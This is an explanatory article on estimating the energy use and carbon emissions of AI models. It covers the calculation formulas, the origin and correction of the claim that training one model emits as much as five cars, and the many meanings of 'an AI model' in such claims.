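# What "an AI model" means in energy and carbon claims, and how training, fine-tuning and use compare

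## How is the footprint of an AI model calculated?

The energy footprint of an AI model is the electricity that computers, and the buildings that house them, use to make and run it. Its carbon footprint is the greenhouse gas that power stations emit in generating that electricity, though some accounts add the emissions from manufacturing the computers. Researchers can seldom read either figure off a single meter, so they calculate it from half a dozen quantities, some known and some guessed. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by Google staff, reports that where developers had not published their emissions, other people's estimates were off by factors of 100 to 100,000.

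### The life of a model

A model is a file of numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. They start out random. During training, a program feeds data through the model, scores the output, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle many times. The parameters then stay fixed, and running the finished model to produce an output is called inference. Training and inference both usually take place on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and a large training run may use thousands of servers.

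The developer starts with development runs, which are experiments, trial settings and failed attempts from which it learns how to build the model. The next stage is pretraining, usually the largest single run, in which the model learns from a very large general dataset. A language model's dataset is text split into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards the successful attempts.

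*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) follows this sequence for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo's developers added two rounds of training after pretraining, one on curated data and one to extend the length of text the model can handle. Each stage also had its own experiments, so development runs recur throughout a project. Inference also happens before release, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. Morrison and colleagues describe that work as functionally identical to serving a model on a large scale.

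After release, users send the model queries, and other people may fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a smaller dataset of their own. Eventually the developer replaces the model and the queries stop, unless the developer has published the model file, in which case anyone with a copy can keep running it.

### Units

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. A chip that draws 600 watts (W) for one hour uses 600 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A thousand kWh make a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a thousand MWh make a gigawatt-hour (GWh). In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie cites company figures of 0.24 Wh for a median text query to Google's Gemini and about 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. She compares the energy used by ten simple questions to about ten seconds of microwaving. Training runs use MWh or GWh. A training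 run can use billions of times as much energy as a query, and it is easy to be off by a factor of a thousand when converting between units.

Emissions are measured in kilograms or tonnes (1,000 kg), usually of CO2e, which converts methane, nitrous oxide and the other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. For electricity, the conversion changes little. The US Environmental Protection Agency's table of grid emissions, *Summary Data* (2025), lists a national average for 2023 of 767.2 pounds of CO2 per MWh and 770.9 pounds of CO2e per MWh.

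### The two formulas

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out the calculation in two steps. With the separate term for server overhead that Morrison and colleagues use, it reads:

Energy (kWh) = number of chips × average power per chip (W) × hours × server overhead × PUE ÷ 1,000

Carbon (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

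Developers often report computing use in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. GPU-hours alone are not enough to calculate energy use, because a chip's power draw depends on its task. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the chips generating attempts drew about 600 W each, while those updating the parameters drew 130 to 220 W because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting.

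Server overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment: ordinary processors, memory, fans, and the switches that connect servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs and that equipment outside the server multiplies the total by a further 1.14, for a combined factor of 1.74. The estimate rests largely on Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems at peak load, so it is only approximate for the older H100 chips to which Morrison and colleagues applied it. Some sources don't need this factor. For example, Patterson and colleagues' "average power per processor" already includes memory, network links, fans and the host processor, so multiplying it by 1.74 would count those parts twice.

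PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, power conversion and lighting add 20% to the computing load. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the operators who responded. That average gives small, old data centres the same weight as large, new ones. Weighting by size lowers it to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Google reports 1.09 for its own fleet in 2025. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.145 for American facilities that served AI equipment in 2024. The survey average is therefore probably too high for a large modern training run, though it is tempting to use when a company discloses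 nothing.

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kWh of electricity. (A figure in kilograms per kWh is the same number in tonnes per MWh.) Carbon intensity varies far more than PUE does. The EPA's 2023 figures, converted from pounds, are about 0.350 kg per kWh for the United States as a whole, 0.334 for the Texas grid and 0.110 for upstate New York. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 2025 averages, counting only CO2, of 0.435 kg for the world, 0.170 for the European Union, 0.530 for China and 0.695 for India.

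### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 1,000 H100 chips for 720 hours (thirty days), and each chip draws 600 W on average. Together the chips draw 600 kW and use 432 MWh over the run. Multiplying by 1.74 for server overhead gives about 752 MWh, and multiplying that by a PUE of 1.2 gives about 902 MWh. At 0.332 kg of CO2e per kWh, the run emits about 299 tonnes of CO2e. The number of chips and the hours are made up, but the power, overhead, PUE and carbon intensity are those that Morrison and colleagues used for their cluster in Texas. The run's total of 720,000 GPU-hours is realistic for a mid-sized model, since pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours and 1,423 MWh.

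The terms are multiplied together, so doubling the number of chips or the hours doubles the result. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 902 | 299 |
| 700 W per chip, the H100's rated maximum | 1,052 | 349 |
| Server overhead left out | 518 | 172 |
| PUE of 1.09 | 819 | 272 |
| PUE of 1.52 | 1,143 | 379 |
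| Carbon intensity of 0.110 (upstate New York) | 902 | 99 |
| Carbon intensity of 0.695 (India, CO2 only) | 902 | 627 |

Moving the run from Texas to upstate New York would change what power stations emit, whereas leaving out the server overhead only lowers the published figure, by more than 40%. Errors and real differences also compound. Over thirty days, the 1,000 chips account for about 90 tonnes with a PUE of 1.09 and New York's electricity, but about 926 tonnes with the rated maximum power, a PUE of 1.52 and India's electricity.

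### Measured and estimated power

Average power per chip is the input outsiders most often lack. Power readings can rarely be retrieved months after a run has ended, but GPU-hours are often public, so many estimates multiply GPU-hours by the chip's thermal design power, the manufacturer's rated maximum. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a paper on predicting chip power, lists this maximum as 700 W for the H100 and 1,200 W for the newer GB200. In its reports on the Llama models, Meta assumed that the chips ran at 100% of rated power throughout.

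In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on servers with eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. They combined measurements from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from runs on up to 64 servers. An idle server drew about 1.8 kW. The highest average draw in any training run was 7.79 kW, 76% of the rated maximum, and even a stress test with every processor at full load peaked at 8.4 kW.

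To show the gap at scale, they considered a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 GPUs in Iowa, training for 90 days. Their model, fitted to the measurements, predicts 7.3 kW per server and 49 GWh in total, while the server's rated power gives 68 GWh. At Iowa's carbon intensity, using rated power adds 8,132 tonnes of CO2e to the estimate.

Rated power can also give an underestimate. Eight chips at 700 W come to only 5.6 kW, well below what a busy server draws, because that sum omits everything in the server except the GPUs. Across the workloads that Newkirk and colleagues used to fit their model, estimates from the server's rating were off by 37% on average and estimates from the chips' rating by 27%. An estimate that assumes maximum power can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether it uses the server's maximum or the chips'. In the worked example, eight chips at 600 W with Epoch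 AI's server factor of 1.53 come to 7.3 kW, the same as the modelled figure for Iowa. This match gives some support for using the factor on H100s, at least for heavy training work, but not for the largest commercial clusters, where tens of thousands of chips work on one model and Newkirk and colleagues had no data.

Measured footprints can also contain errors. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compared external meters with CodeCarbon, a software tool that estimates power while a program runs. CodeCarbon's estimates generally rose from small models to large ones, as the meter readings did, but they were consistently too low. A footprint described as measured may come from a meter at the plug or from software inside the computer, and the two can give different figures.

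### Adding a lifetime of use

So far the example covers a single training run. For the whole life of a model, Patterson and colleagues give a formula that adds use:

Lifetime energy = training energy + (number of queries × energy per query)

Multiplying the sum by the carbon intensity gives the lifetime emissions. If the invented model answered a billion queries at 0.24 Wh each, serving them would add 240 MWh, bringing the total to about 1,142 MWh and 379 tonnes. The break-even point is the number of queries at which the second term equals the first.

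This formula can mislead in two ways. It applies one carbon intensity to both training and use, although a company may train a model in one region and serve it from several others. It also assumes that both terms include the same equipment. Some published figures for energy per query count only the GPUs, and Ritchie notes that GPUs may account for only 50% to 60% of the energy of a very large data centre. Adding such a figure to a training total that includes cooling makes the footprint of use look smaller than it is.

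Idle time makes the second term harder still to pin down. User demand rises and falls through the day, and operators keep enough servers switched on for the peak. Smith and colleagues therefore calculate a server's average power as a weighted mean:

Average power = (operating power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Smith and colleagues set idle power at 20% of a server's rated power, and assume 80% utilisation for training and 20% for inference by 2030. If a 10.2 kW server draws 76% of its rated power when busy, as in Newkirk and colleagues' heaviest run, it averages about 6.6 kW in training and 3.2 kW in inference. About half of the inference average is power drawn while the server is idle. Whoever calculates a per-query figure decides whether to include a share of that idle power. The utilisation rates come from conversations with people in the industry, and Smith and colleagues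 had little measured data to check them against.

### What a claim has to settle

Anyone who states a footprint for "an AI model" must specify four things for the number to be meaningful. The first is the model's name, size and version. The second is the stage covered: the final training run alone, all the development runs as well, fine-tuning, a single query or a lifetime of queries. The third is the hardware and electricity used, including the type of chip, its average power, the PUE and the carbon intensity of the grid. The fourth is the accounting rule, which determines whether the carbon intensity is that of the local grid (location-based) or of the electricity the company has contracted for (market-based), and whether the total includes embodied emissions from making the equipment.

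## Which model emitted as much carbon as five cars?

The best-known claim about AI's carbon footprint, that training a single model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes, is based on an estimate for an automated search through thousands of candidate model designs. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) published the estimate, 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 tonnes), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text). None of the models in their paper emitted that much in training. Google, which ran the search, later put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes.

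### The 2019 estimates

Strubell and colleagues, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to show other researchers how much their computing cost and how much carbon it emitted. The developers of well-known language models had published how long training took and on which chips, but not how much energy it used. Strubell and colleagues therefore ran each model's code for up to a day, nearly always on a single Titan X graphics card, and repeatedly sampled the power draw. They scaled the average up to the number of chips in the original run and multiplied it by the published training time. To estimate emissions, they used a PUE of 1.58, the global average for 2018, and the US average carbon intensity of 0.954 pounds per kWh.

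One of the models they studied was the Transformer, a 2017 network design that large language models still use. Its developers had trained the larger of two versions on eight P100 GPUs for 84 hours. At an estimated 1,515 W, that training would have used about 201 kWh (1,515 × 84 × 1.58 ÷ 1,000) and emitted 192 pounds of CO2e.

The table lists the main estimates. The last column shows each one divided by 126,000 pounds, the paper's figure for an average car's lifetime emissions, including fuel.

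| Work | Energy (kWh) | CO2e (pounds) | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small Transformer | 27 | 26 | 0.0002 |
| Training the large Transformer | 201 | 192 | 0.0015 |
| Training BERT, a Google language model | 1,507 | 1,438 | 0.011 |
| Developing one language-processing system | about 82,250 | 78,468 | 0.62 |
| Neural architecture search | 656,347 | 626,155 | 5.0 |

The fourth row is the most reliable of the large figures because it describes Strubell's own project, for which the team had logs. Over 172 days, the researchers ran 4,789 training jobs. Some crashed within minutes, and others lasted up to nine days. The work kept about 60 GPUs running around the clock. Training the finished system once emitted only 39 pounds, so developing it emitted about 2,000 times as much as the final run. For the last row, Strubell and colleagues had no logs and worked from another team's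 description of its search.

### What the search did

A neural network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, their order, and how they connect. People usually design it by hand. In a neural architecture search, a program generates many architectures, trains a model from each, and keeps the ones that do best.

Three Google researchers, So, Liang and Le, ran the search and described it in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019). Their program encoded each architecture as a list of settings and started from the existing Transformer. It changed settings at random to produce "child" models, trained each child for a while on English-to-German translation, and scored the result. It then produced more children from the high scorers and removed the low scorers.

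To avoid the large amount of computation needed to train every child in full, So and colleagues set hurdles. Each child first trained for 60,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. Once enough children had done this to set an average score, only those that beat it could train for longer. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 children never passed the first hurdle. The search took 979 million steps, equal to about 3,260 full training runs of 300,000 steps each. Afterwards the researchers trained the best 20 candidates in full and named the winner the Evolved Transformer.

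A search produces a design, which other people can then use in their own models. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) describes translation as a stand-in for language tasks in general. So and colleagues found that the new design also predicted English text better than the old one, without further search.

### From a table row to a headline

The misreading had some basis in the 2019 paper. A summary table on its first page compares AI with familiar sources of carbon, such as flights and cars. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", it lists the large Transformer at 192 pounds and, on the next line, "w/ neural architecture search" at 626,155 pounds. Specialists would have known that such a search involves thousands of training runs, but other readers could reasonably conclude that the larger figure was for training one model.

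One of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, where it spread widely and news outlets picked it up, according to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote. The headline in MIT Technology Review was about training "a single AI model", and the article opened by saying that training common large models can emit 626,000 pounds. Several paragraphs later, it attributed the extreme figure to architecture search. Without the search, the highest figure it gave was roughly 1,400 pounds for BERT, less than a four-hundredth of the opening figure. It described this as close to one passenger's share of a return flight across the United States.

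The article also called the research a life cycle assessment, although Strubell and colleagues had counted only the electricity used to run the computers. According to the article, the car's 126,000 pounds of emissions include its manufacture, so the comparison counts emissions from making the cars but not from making the chips.

Other outlets repeated the short version, including TechRadar, which wrote of "a single machine learning algorithm". A 2020 MIT News article more carefully attributed the emissions to "training and searching a certain neural network architecture", but few readers would gather from this that the searching accounted for nearly all the emissions.

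Researchers made the same mistake. In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues noted that more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study for the carbon emissions of AI models. Some of these papers stated that training the Evolved Transformer itself had taken over two million GPU-hours and emitted as much carbon as five cars. Patterson and colleagues also say the 2019 study was the source of a projection that training one hypothetical future model would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% still repeated the five-car claim, applying it to large language models.

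### The correction

In 2021, Patterson and colleagues recalculated the search's emissions from Google's own records. The search used 32,633 chip-hours in a data centre in Georgia, on TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that Google designs for machine learning. Each chip, with its share of the server, drew 208 W on average, and the data centre's PUE was 1.10. The search therefore used about 7.5 MWh, and at 0.431 kg of CO2e per kWh it emitted 3.2 tonnes. That is 1/88 of the 2019 estimate and about 1/18 of the figure for one car.

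Most of the gap comes from the size of the models. Strubell and colleagues used the speed of the large Transformer on eight chips to estimate how long 979 million steps would take on GPUs. But the search had trained models the size of the small Transformer, each on one chip. A step of the large model takes 2.3 times as long and uses eight chips instead of one, which together account for a factor of 18.7.

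Patterson and colleagues call the smaller set-up a "proxy task", a stand-in that takes less computing than the real one. An outsider could easily have missed it, because So and colleagues had written that they could find no adequate proxy task. They meant that training on less data or stopping very early predicted the final results poorly. They mentioned the model size and the single chip only in passing, and Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were "scattered in several subsections".

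Strubell and colleagues listed the search twice in their full table of results, once for GPUs and once for TPUs. The TPU row gives 32,623 TPU-hours, almost exactly what Google later reported. But Google had not published how much power a TPU draws, so that row's energy and carbon columns are blank, and the only carbon figure for the search is the one in the GPU row.

The next table changes one input at a time, keeping the earlier changes, to get from the old estimate to the new one. The intermediate estimates follow from inputs that Patterson and colleagues published.

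| Assumption changed | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (2019 estimate) | 656 | 284 |
| Small model on one chip | 35 | 15 |
| TPUs in place of P100 GPUs | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 in place of 1.58 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Georgia's electricity in place of the US average | 7.5 | 3.2 |

Nearly all of the error came from the energy estimate, which was about 88 times too high (656 MWh instead of 7.5 MWh). The carbon intensity of the electricity made almost no difference, because the US average in the 2019 paper works out at 0.433 kg per kWh and the figure for Georgia is 0.431.

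The people who made the correction had an interest in the result. Seven of the nine authors worked at Google, including all three who had run the search. They also had data that Strubell and colleagues lacked, and in 2022 they called the original estimate understandable for that reason. Outsiders can check the factor of 18.7, because the model size and the number of chips are in the 2019 search paper, but they cannot check the 208 W. Correcting only those two details, while still assuming the old GPUs and an average data centre, gives 15 tonnes, about a quarter of one car's emissions. Only the remaining factor of nearly five depends on Google's account of its chips and data centres.

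At least one revision was unfavourable to Google. For ordinary training of the large Transformer on P100s, Strubell and colleagues estimated 189 W per chip in 2019. Patterson and colleagues later measured 296 W, including the rest of the server, which raises the run's energy from 201 to 316 kWh. The 2019 method was reasonable for ordinary training runs, though its result for this one was somewhat low.

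### The search and the model it found

Training the Evolved Transformer is a separate and much smaller job than the search, so the headline would have been wrong even if the search had emitted 284 tonnes. A medium-sized version, which translates as well as the large Transformer, takes about 120 TPU-hours and 30 kWh to train. The search used as much energy as 250 of these training runs.

Google's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) puts the training at 2.4 kg of CO2e, 120,000 times less than five cars. That figure subtracts the clean energy that Google buys for its data centre in Iowa. On Iowa's grid electricity alone, the same run emits 14.3 kg, and the ratio falls to about 20,000. Counting the clean energy purchases therefore removes about five-sixths of the emissions, but the five-car headline is far too high under either accounting rule.

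Some of the search's emissions may belong in the footprint of the models that use its result. Patterson and colleagues argue that a search is done once for a whole class of problems, so adding all of its emissions to each model's footprint would count them many times. They estimate that using the Evolved Transformer design for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. The saving depends on the size of the model. On TPUs, the large Transformer takes 40 kWh to train and the medium Evolved Transformer 30 kWh, so it would take about 750 training runs at that scale to save as much energy as the search used, whereas training Meena once was enough. If nobody reuses the result of a search, all of its emissions belong to the project that ran it.

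### Models that have passed the figure

Soon after the disputed five-car figure appeared, single training runs were emitting more than that. The paper with the correction also estimates that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly as much as ten cars over their lifetimes. OpenAI supplied the chips' power draw and the PUE, but the estimate assumes the US average carbon intensity for electricity.

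Later training runs emitted much more. Luccioni and colleagues cite developers' own reports of about 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3.1 family, equal to about 22 and 199 cars. Each total covers several models, so neither is the footprint of a single model either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates 8,930 tons for the largest Llama 3.1 model alone. Luccioni and colleagues liken such pretraining runs to the 2019 search because few organisations can afford them and many people reuse the result.

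The AI Index still uses Strubell's figure for a car's lifetime emissions. It estimates the carbon emissions from training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 72,816 tons. Quartz concluded from this that training "a single model" had emitted more than roughly 1,000 cars do in their lifetimes. Unlike the old headline, Quartz's version names the model. The number is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates 154,000 tons for the same model, assuming 310 GWh of electricity, all of it from natural gas.

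Most training is far smaller than this. Of the language models for which Luccioni and colleagues found data, the smallest took 0.8 MWh to pretrain, and they note that AI training in general often emits less than the 26 pounds from training the small Transformer. The five-car figure is now hundreds of times too low for the largest models and thousands of times too high for most others.

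## What can "an AI model" refer to?

In claims about energy and carbon, "an AI model" can mean a kind of program, a design, a single trained file, a family of files, a product or a larger system. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term covers both simple programs that run on an ordinary computer and models that need thousands of GPUs to train and dozens to run. The table gives an example of each meaning and a mistake it can lead to.

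| Meaning | Example | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of model | A text classifier; a chatbot | Applying a chatbot's energy use to a spam filter |
| A design | The Transformer | Assuming that all models with the design use similar energy |
| One trained file | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Assuming that the file uses the same energy in every setting |
| A family | Llama 3.1 | Giving one member the emissions of all |
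| A product | ChatGPT; the Gemini app | Assuming that one unchanging model answers every request |
| A system | A coding agent | Counting one request as one run of a model |

### Kinds of model

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) measured how much inference energy differs between kinds of model. The researchers tested 88 models on ten tasks. They chose the eight most downloaded models for each task from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and added eight general-purpose models. Each specialised model handled 1,000 queries from each of three datasets, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. The models ran on Nvidia A100 chips in an Amazon data centre in Oregon, and the CodeCarbon software recorded the energy they used.

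Classifying text, for instance deciding whether a film review is positive, took 0.002 kWh per 1,000 queries on average. Generating images took 2.9 kWh, over 1,450 times as much. A classifier only chooses from a short list of labels, while a text generator chooses each token from its entire vocabulary and runs again for the next one. An image generator has to produce every pixel of a picture. Image generators also varied greatly, and the least efficient used 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images.

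Luccioni and colleagues also compared specialised and general-purpose models on the same tasks. A version of BERT fine-tuned to rate reviews emitted 0.32 g of CO2e per 1,000 queries. BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose model with about 7 billion parameters, emitted 4.67 g for text classification, nearly 15 times as much. Part of that gap comes from BLOOMz's size. In question answering, a larger BERT model emitted 0.70 g, while two general-purpose models of roughly similar size emitted about 2.35 g each, about 3.4 times as much. The paper's abstract calls general-purpose models "orders of magnitude more expensive", but most of the pairs the paper quotes differ by factors of between 3 and about 33. The general-purpose models were also more accurate on average at classifying text.

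These results are now mainly of historical interest. The text generators wrote only ten tokens per query, far fewer than in a typical chatbot answer, and the researchers ran queries one at a time, whereas commercial services process many together. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study from Microsoft, which sells AI services, estimates that prominent figures that don't reflect commercial conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. The ranking of tasks is more reliable than the absolute values, but it has also changed.

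AI Energy Score, a newer public leaderboard, uses an adapted version of the 2024 method. According to its documentation, it counts only GPU energy and relies mainly on H100 chips. The next table shows the 2024 averages beside the lowest and highest results in the leaderboard's December 2025 edition.

| Task | 2024 average (Wh per 1,000 queries) | December 2025 range (Wh per 1,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|
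| Text classification | 2 | 0.22 to 27.79 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 3 | 0.06 to 178 |
| Image classification | 7 | 0.30 to 2.64 |
| Summarising text | 49 | 0.78 to 34.81 |
| Describing an image | 63 | 46 to 180 |
| Generating text | 47 | 1.31 to 3,426 |
| Generating text with reasoning | not tested | 267 to 18,992 |
| Generating an image | 2,907 | 187 to 1,640 |

The two columns cover different models and different equipment. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, was the least efficient model in the 2024 test, at 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images, but it used only 1.64 kWh in the leaderboard test, a seventh as much. The older figure includes energy used by the server's main processor and memory, and by seven other GPUs that were idle during the test.

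An image no longer necessarily takes more energy than a text answer. On the leaderboard, Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 1,720 Wh per 1,000 text queries, slightly more than Stable Diffusion XL uses for 1,000 images. Classifiers still use relatively little energy. The leaderboard's specialised text classifiers all use less than 1 Wh per 1,000 queries, while the general-purpose T5 models use 2.22 to 27.79 Wh for the same task. Even the smallest T5 uses more than twice as much as a specialised classifier several times its size, which supports the 2024 finding.

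A specialised model saves energy only if it can do the job. *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models* (Garg, Gaba and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of at most 250 million parameters with much larger models on six tasks. One with only 14 million parameters classified 95% of Yelp reviews correctly, against 94% for Qwen3, a general-purpose model with 235 billion. On coding problems, however, the best small model solved 13%, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 66%. Users can therefore choose between models with very different footprints for sorting reviews, but they have less choice for writing code.

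### Designs, files and families

Google's T5 is a single design in several sizes, and the largest uses 12.5 times as much energy as the smallest to classify text. A claim about "the T5 model" could refer to any of these sizes. Only the files that developers train from a design can run, so strictly speaking the design itself has no energy use, apart from the energy used to find it.

Developers also release many files under one name. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists ten, which Meta released in two batches three months apart. They come in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), each with a base model and an "Instruct" version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. Six of the ten are in the second batch, Llama 3.1.

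Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the page from which people download the smallest Llama 3.1 model, lists how much each size contributed to the family's 11,390 tonnes of CO2e:

| Size | GPU-hours (millions) | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.46 | 420 |
| 70 billion | 7.0 | 2,040 |
| 405 billion | 30.84 | 8,930 |
| All three | 39.3 | 11,390 |

The 405-billion-parameter model accounts for 78% of the total. The total appears above the table on the 8-billion-parameter model's page, so a reader could easily attribute all 11,390 tonnes to the smaller model, a figure 27 times too high. A reader could also make the reverse mistake and take one model's figure for the whole family's. For the later Llama 4 models, ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, an entry in a website's archive of company documents, quotes Meta's total of 1,999 tonnes, while Luccioni and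 colleagues' *Misinformation by Omission* lists 1,354 tonnes for Llama 4 Scout alone.

Even the exact file name may not be enough to identify what an energy claim covers. Some models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning, and users can switch this on or off. Fortune (2025) reported the leaderboard's results for one such model, a version of Microsoft's Phi 4, which used about 18 Wh for 1,000 queries with reasoning off and 9,462 Wh for the same queries with it on. The parameters were identical in both tests, so a claim about using this model has to include the setting.

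### Products and systems

Most people know AI through products, whose names give little indication of which model is running. "Gemini" is the name of both Google's chatbot app and the family of models behind it, and the two are easily confused. Fortune attributes Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt to the "Gemini AI service", while Ebert and colleagues attribute it to "Gemini, their generative AI model". The figure, which Google published in August 2025, reflects the prompts people sent and the models in use at the time, so it may not hold after an upgrade.

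A product can also use several models at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described it as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, a component that decides which of them should handle each request. An average per query then depends on the router as well as on the models. Suppose that a fast model uses 0.2 Wh per query and a reasoning model 4 Wh. If the router sends 10% of queries to the reasoning model, the average is 0.58 Wh. If it sends 20%, the average rises to 0.96 Wh, although neither model has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

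Outsiders can't easily correct for this. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Users may know the exact name and number of their model without knowing whether it is efficient.

Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, published estimates of commercial models' energy use in September 2026. It measured more than 20 downloadable models on known hardware, then matched each commercial model from OpenAI or Anthropic to the downloadable models with the closest observed performance and inferred its energy use from theirs. For Gemini, it started from Google's published figure, because Google runs Gemini on TPUs, whose energy use outsiders can't measure directly. It found that the energy used for the same task can vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. The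 most capable versions, such as Anthropic's Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as light versions such as Haiku.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so its estimates leave out differences in the length of the models' answers. The estimates also depend on how well the matching works, which nobody can check until the companies release measurements. Boris Gamazaychikov, who runs Sustainable AI Group, helped create AI Energy Score and co-wrote both *Misinformation by Omission* and the paper by Ebert and colleagues. Much of the public evidence on how models differ therefore comes from a small group of researchers.

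A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a search engine or tools for running code. Google Search, for example, finds and ranks existing pages, and now often also uses a language model to summarize them. Ebert and colleagues calculate how much energy Google searches would have used in 2025 if each had used as much as a Gemini prompt. They put the increase since 2009 at sixfold, but their inputs (792 billion searches at 0.3 Wh in 2009, against 5 trillion at 0.24 Wh in 2025) give about fivefold. All of that increase comes from the number of searches, since the assumed energy per search is lower than in 2009. The calculation is little help in estimating how much energy the AI summaries add, because it compares a whole search on 2009 hardware with a chatbot prompt on modern chips.

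An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, so a single request can set off dozens of runs of the model. Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical session with an agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model. Multiplying the number of user requests by an energy figure for one chatbot answer would miss most of an agent's energy use.

### Published ranges

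The phrase "an AI model" covers systems that use very different amounts of energy. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues report that pretraining language models took from 0.8 MWh, for a 20-million-parameter version of OLMo, to 3,500 MWh, for Llama 4 Scout. For inference, they report a range of 0.06 to 3,426 Wh per 1,000 queries across several kinds of model.

Both upper limits are too low. The pretraining range omits Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published its emissions and GPU-hours but not its energy. Multiplying its 30.84 million GPU-hours by the chips' rated 700 W gives about 21,600 MWh, six times the range's maximum. This excludes the rest of the server and the cooling, but probably overstates the chips' own use, because chips usually draw less than their rated power. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is higher still, at 310,000 MWh, almost 400,000 times the energy of the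 small OLMo. For inference, the December 2025 leaderboard raised the maximum to 18,992 Wh by adding reasoning models.

The models at either end of the inference range do different jobs. The one at 0.06 Wh, a tiny version of BERT, can only mark the words in a passage that answer a question, while the one at 18,992 Wh writes long chains of reasoning. Ebert and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that people call both of them "AI models", and it is fair as a way to show how widely energy use varies among things given that name. But users could not cut their energy use by a factor of 300,000 by picking a better model, because these two are not alternatives for the same job.

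### Why size does not settle the matter

Developers publish a model's number of parameters more often than any other fact about it, but that number alone is not a reliable guide to energy use. Bigger models tend to use more energy when the design, training data and hardware are the same. When these differ, a smaller model can use more energy than a bigger one.

Patterson and colleagues report in a 2021 paper that training GShard, a Google translation model, took 24 MWh. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, about 53 times as much, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and GShard has about 600 billion.

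The main reason is that GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. GPT-3 is a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters. GShard is a "mixture of experts" model. Its designers divided many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and a small component sends each token to just a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters. In GShard they make up 0.25% of the total, or about 1.5 billion.

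According to Patterson and colleagues, training GShard took about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 24 times as many. Google's chips also did 2.2 times as many operations per unit of energy as the Nvidia chips that OpenAI used. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the whole difference in training energy. Most of GShard's advantage therefore came from needing less calculation, and the rest came from more efficient hardware. GShard only translates, however, so the comparison does not show that a model like it could have replaced GPT-3.

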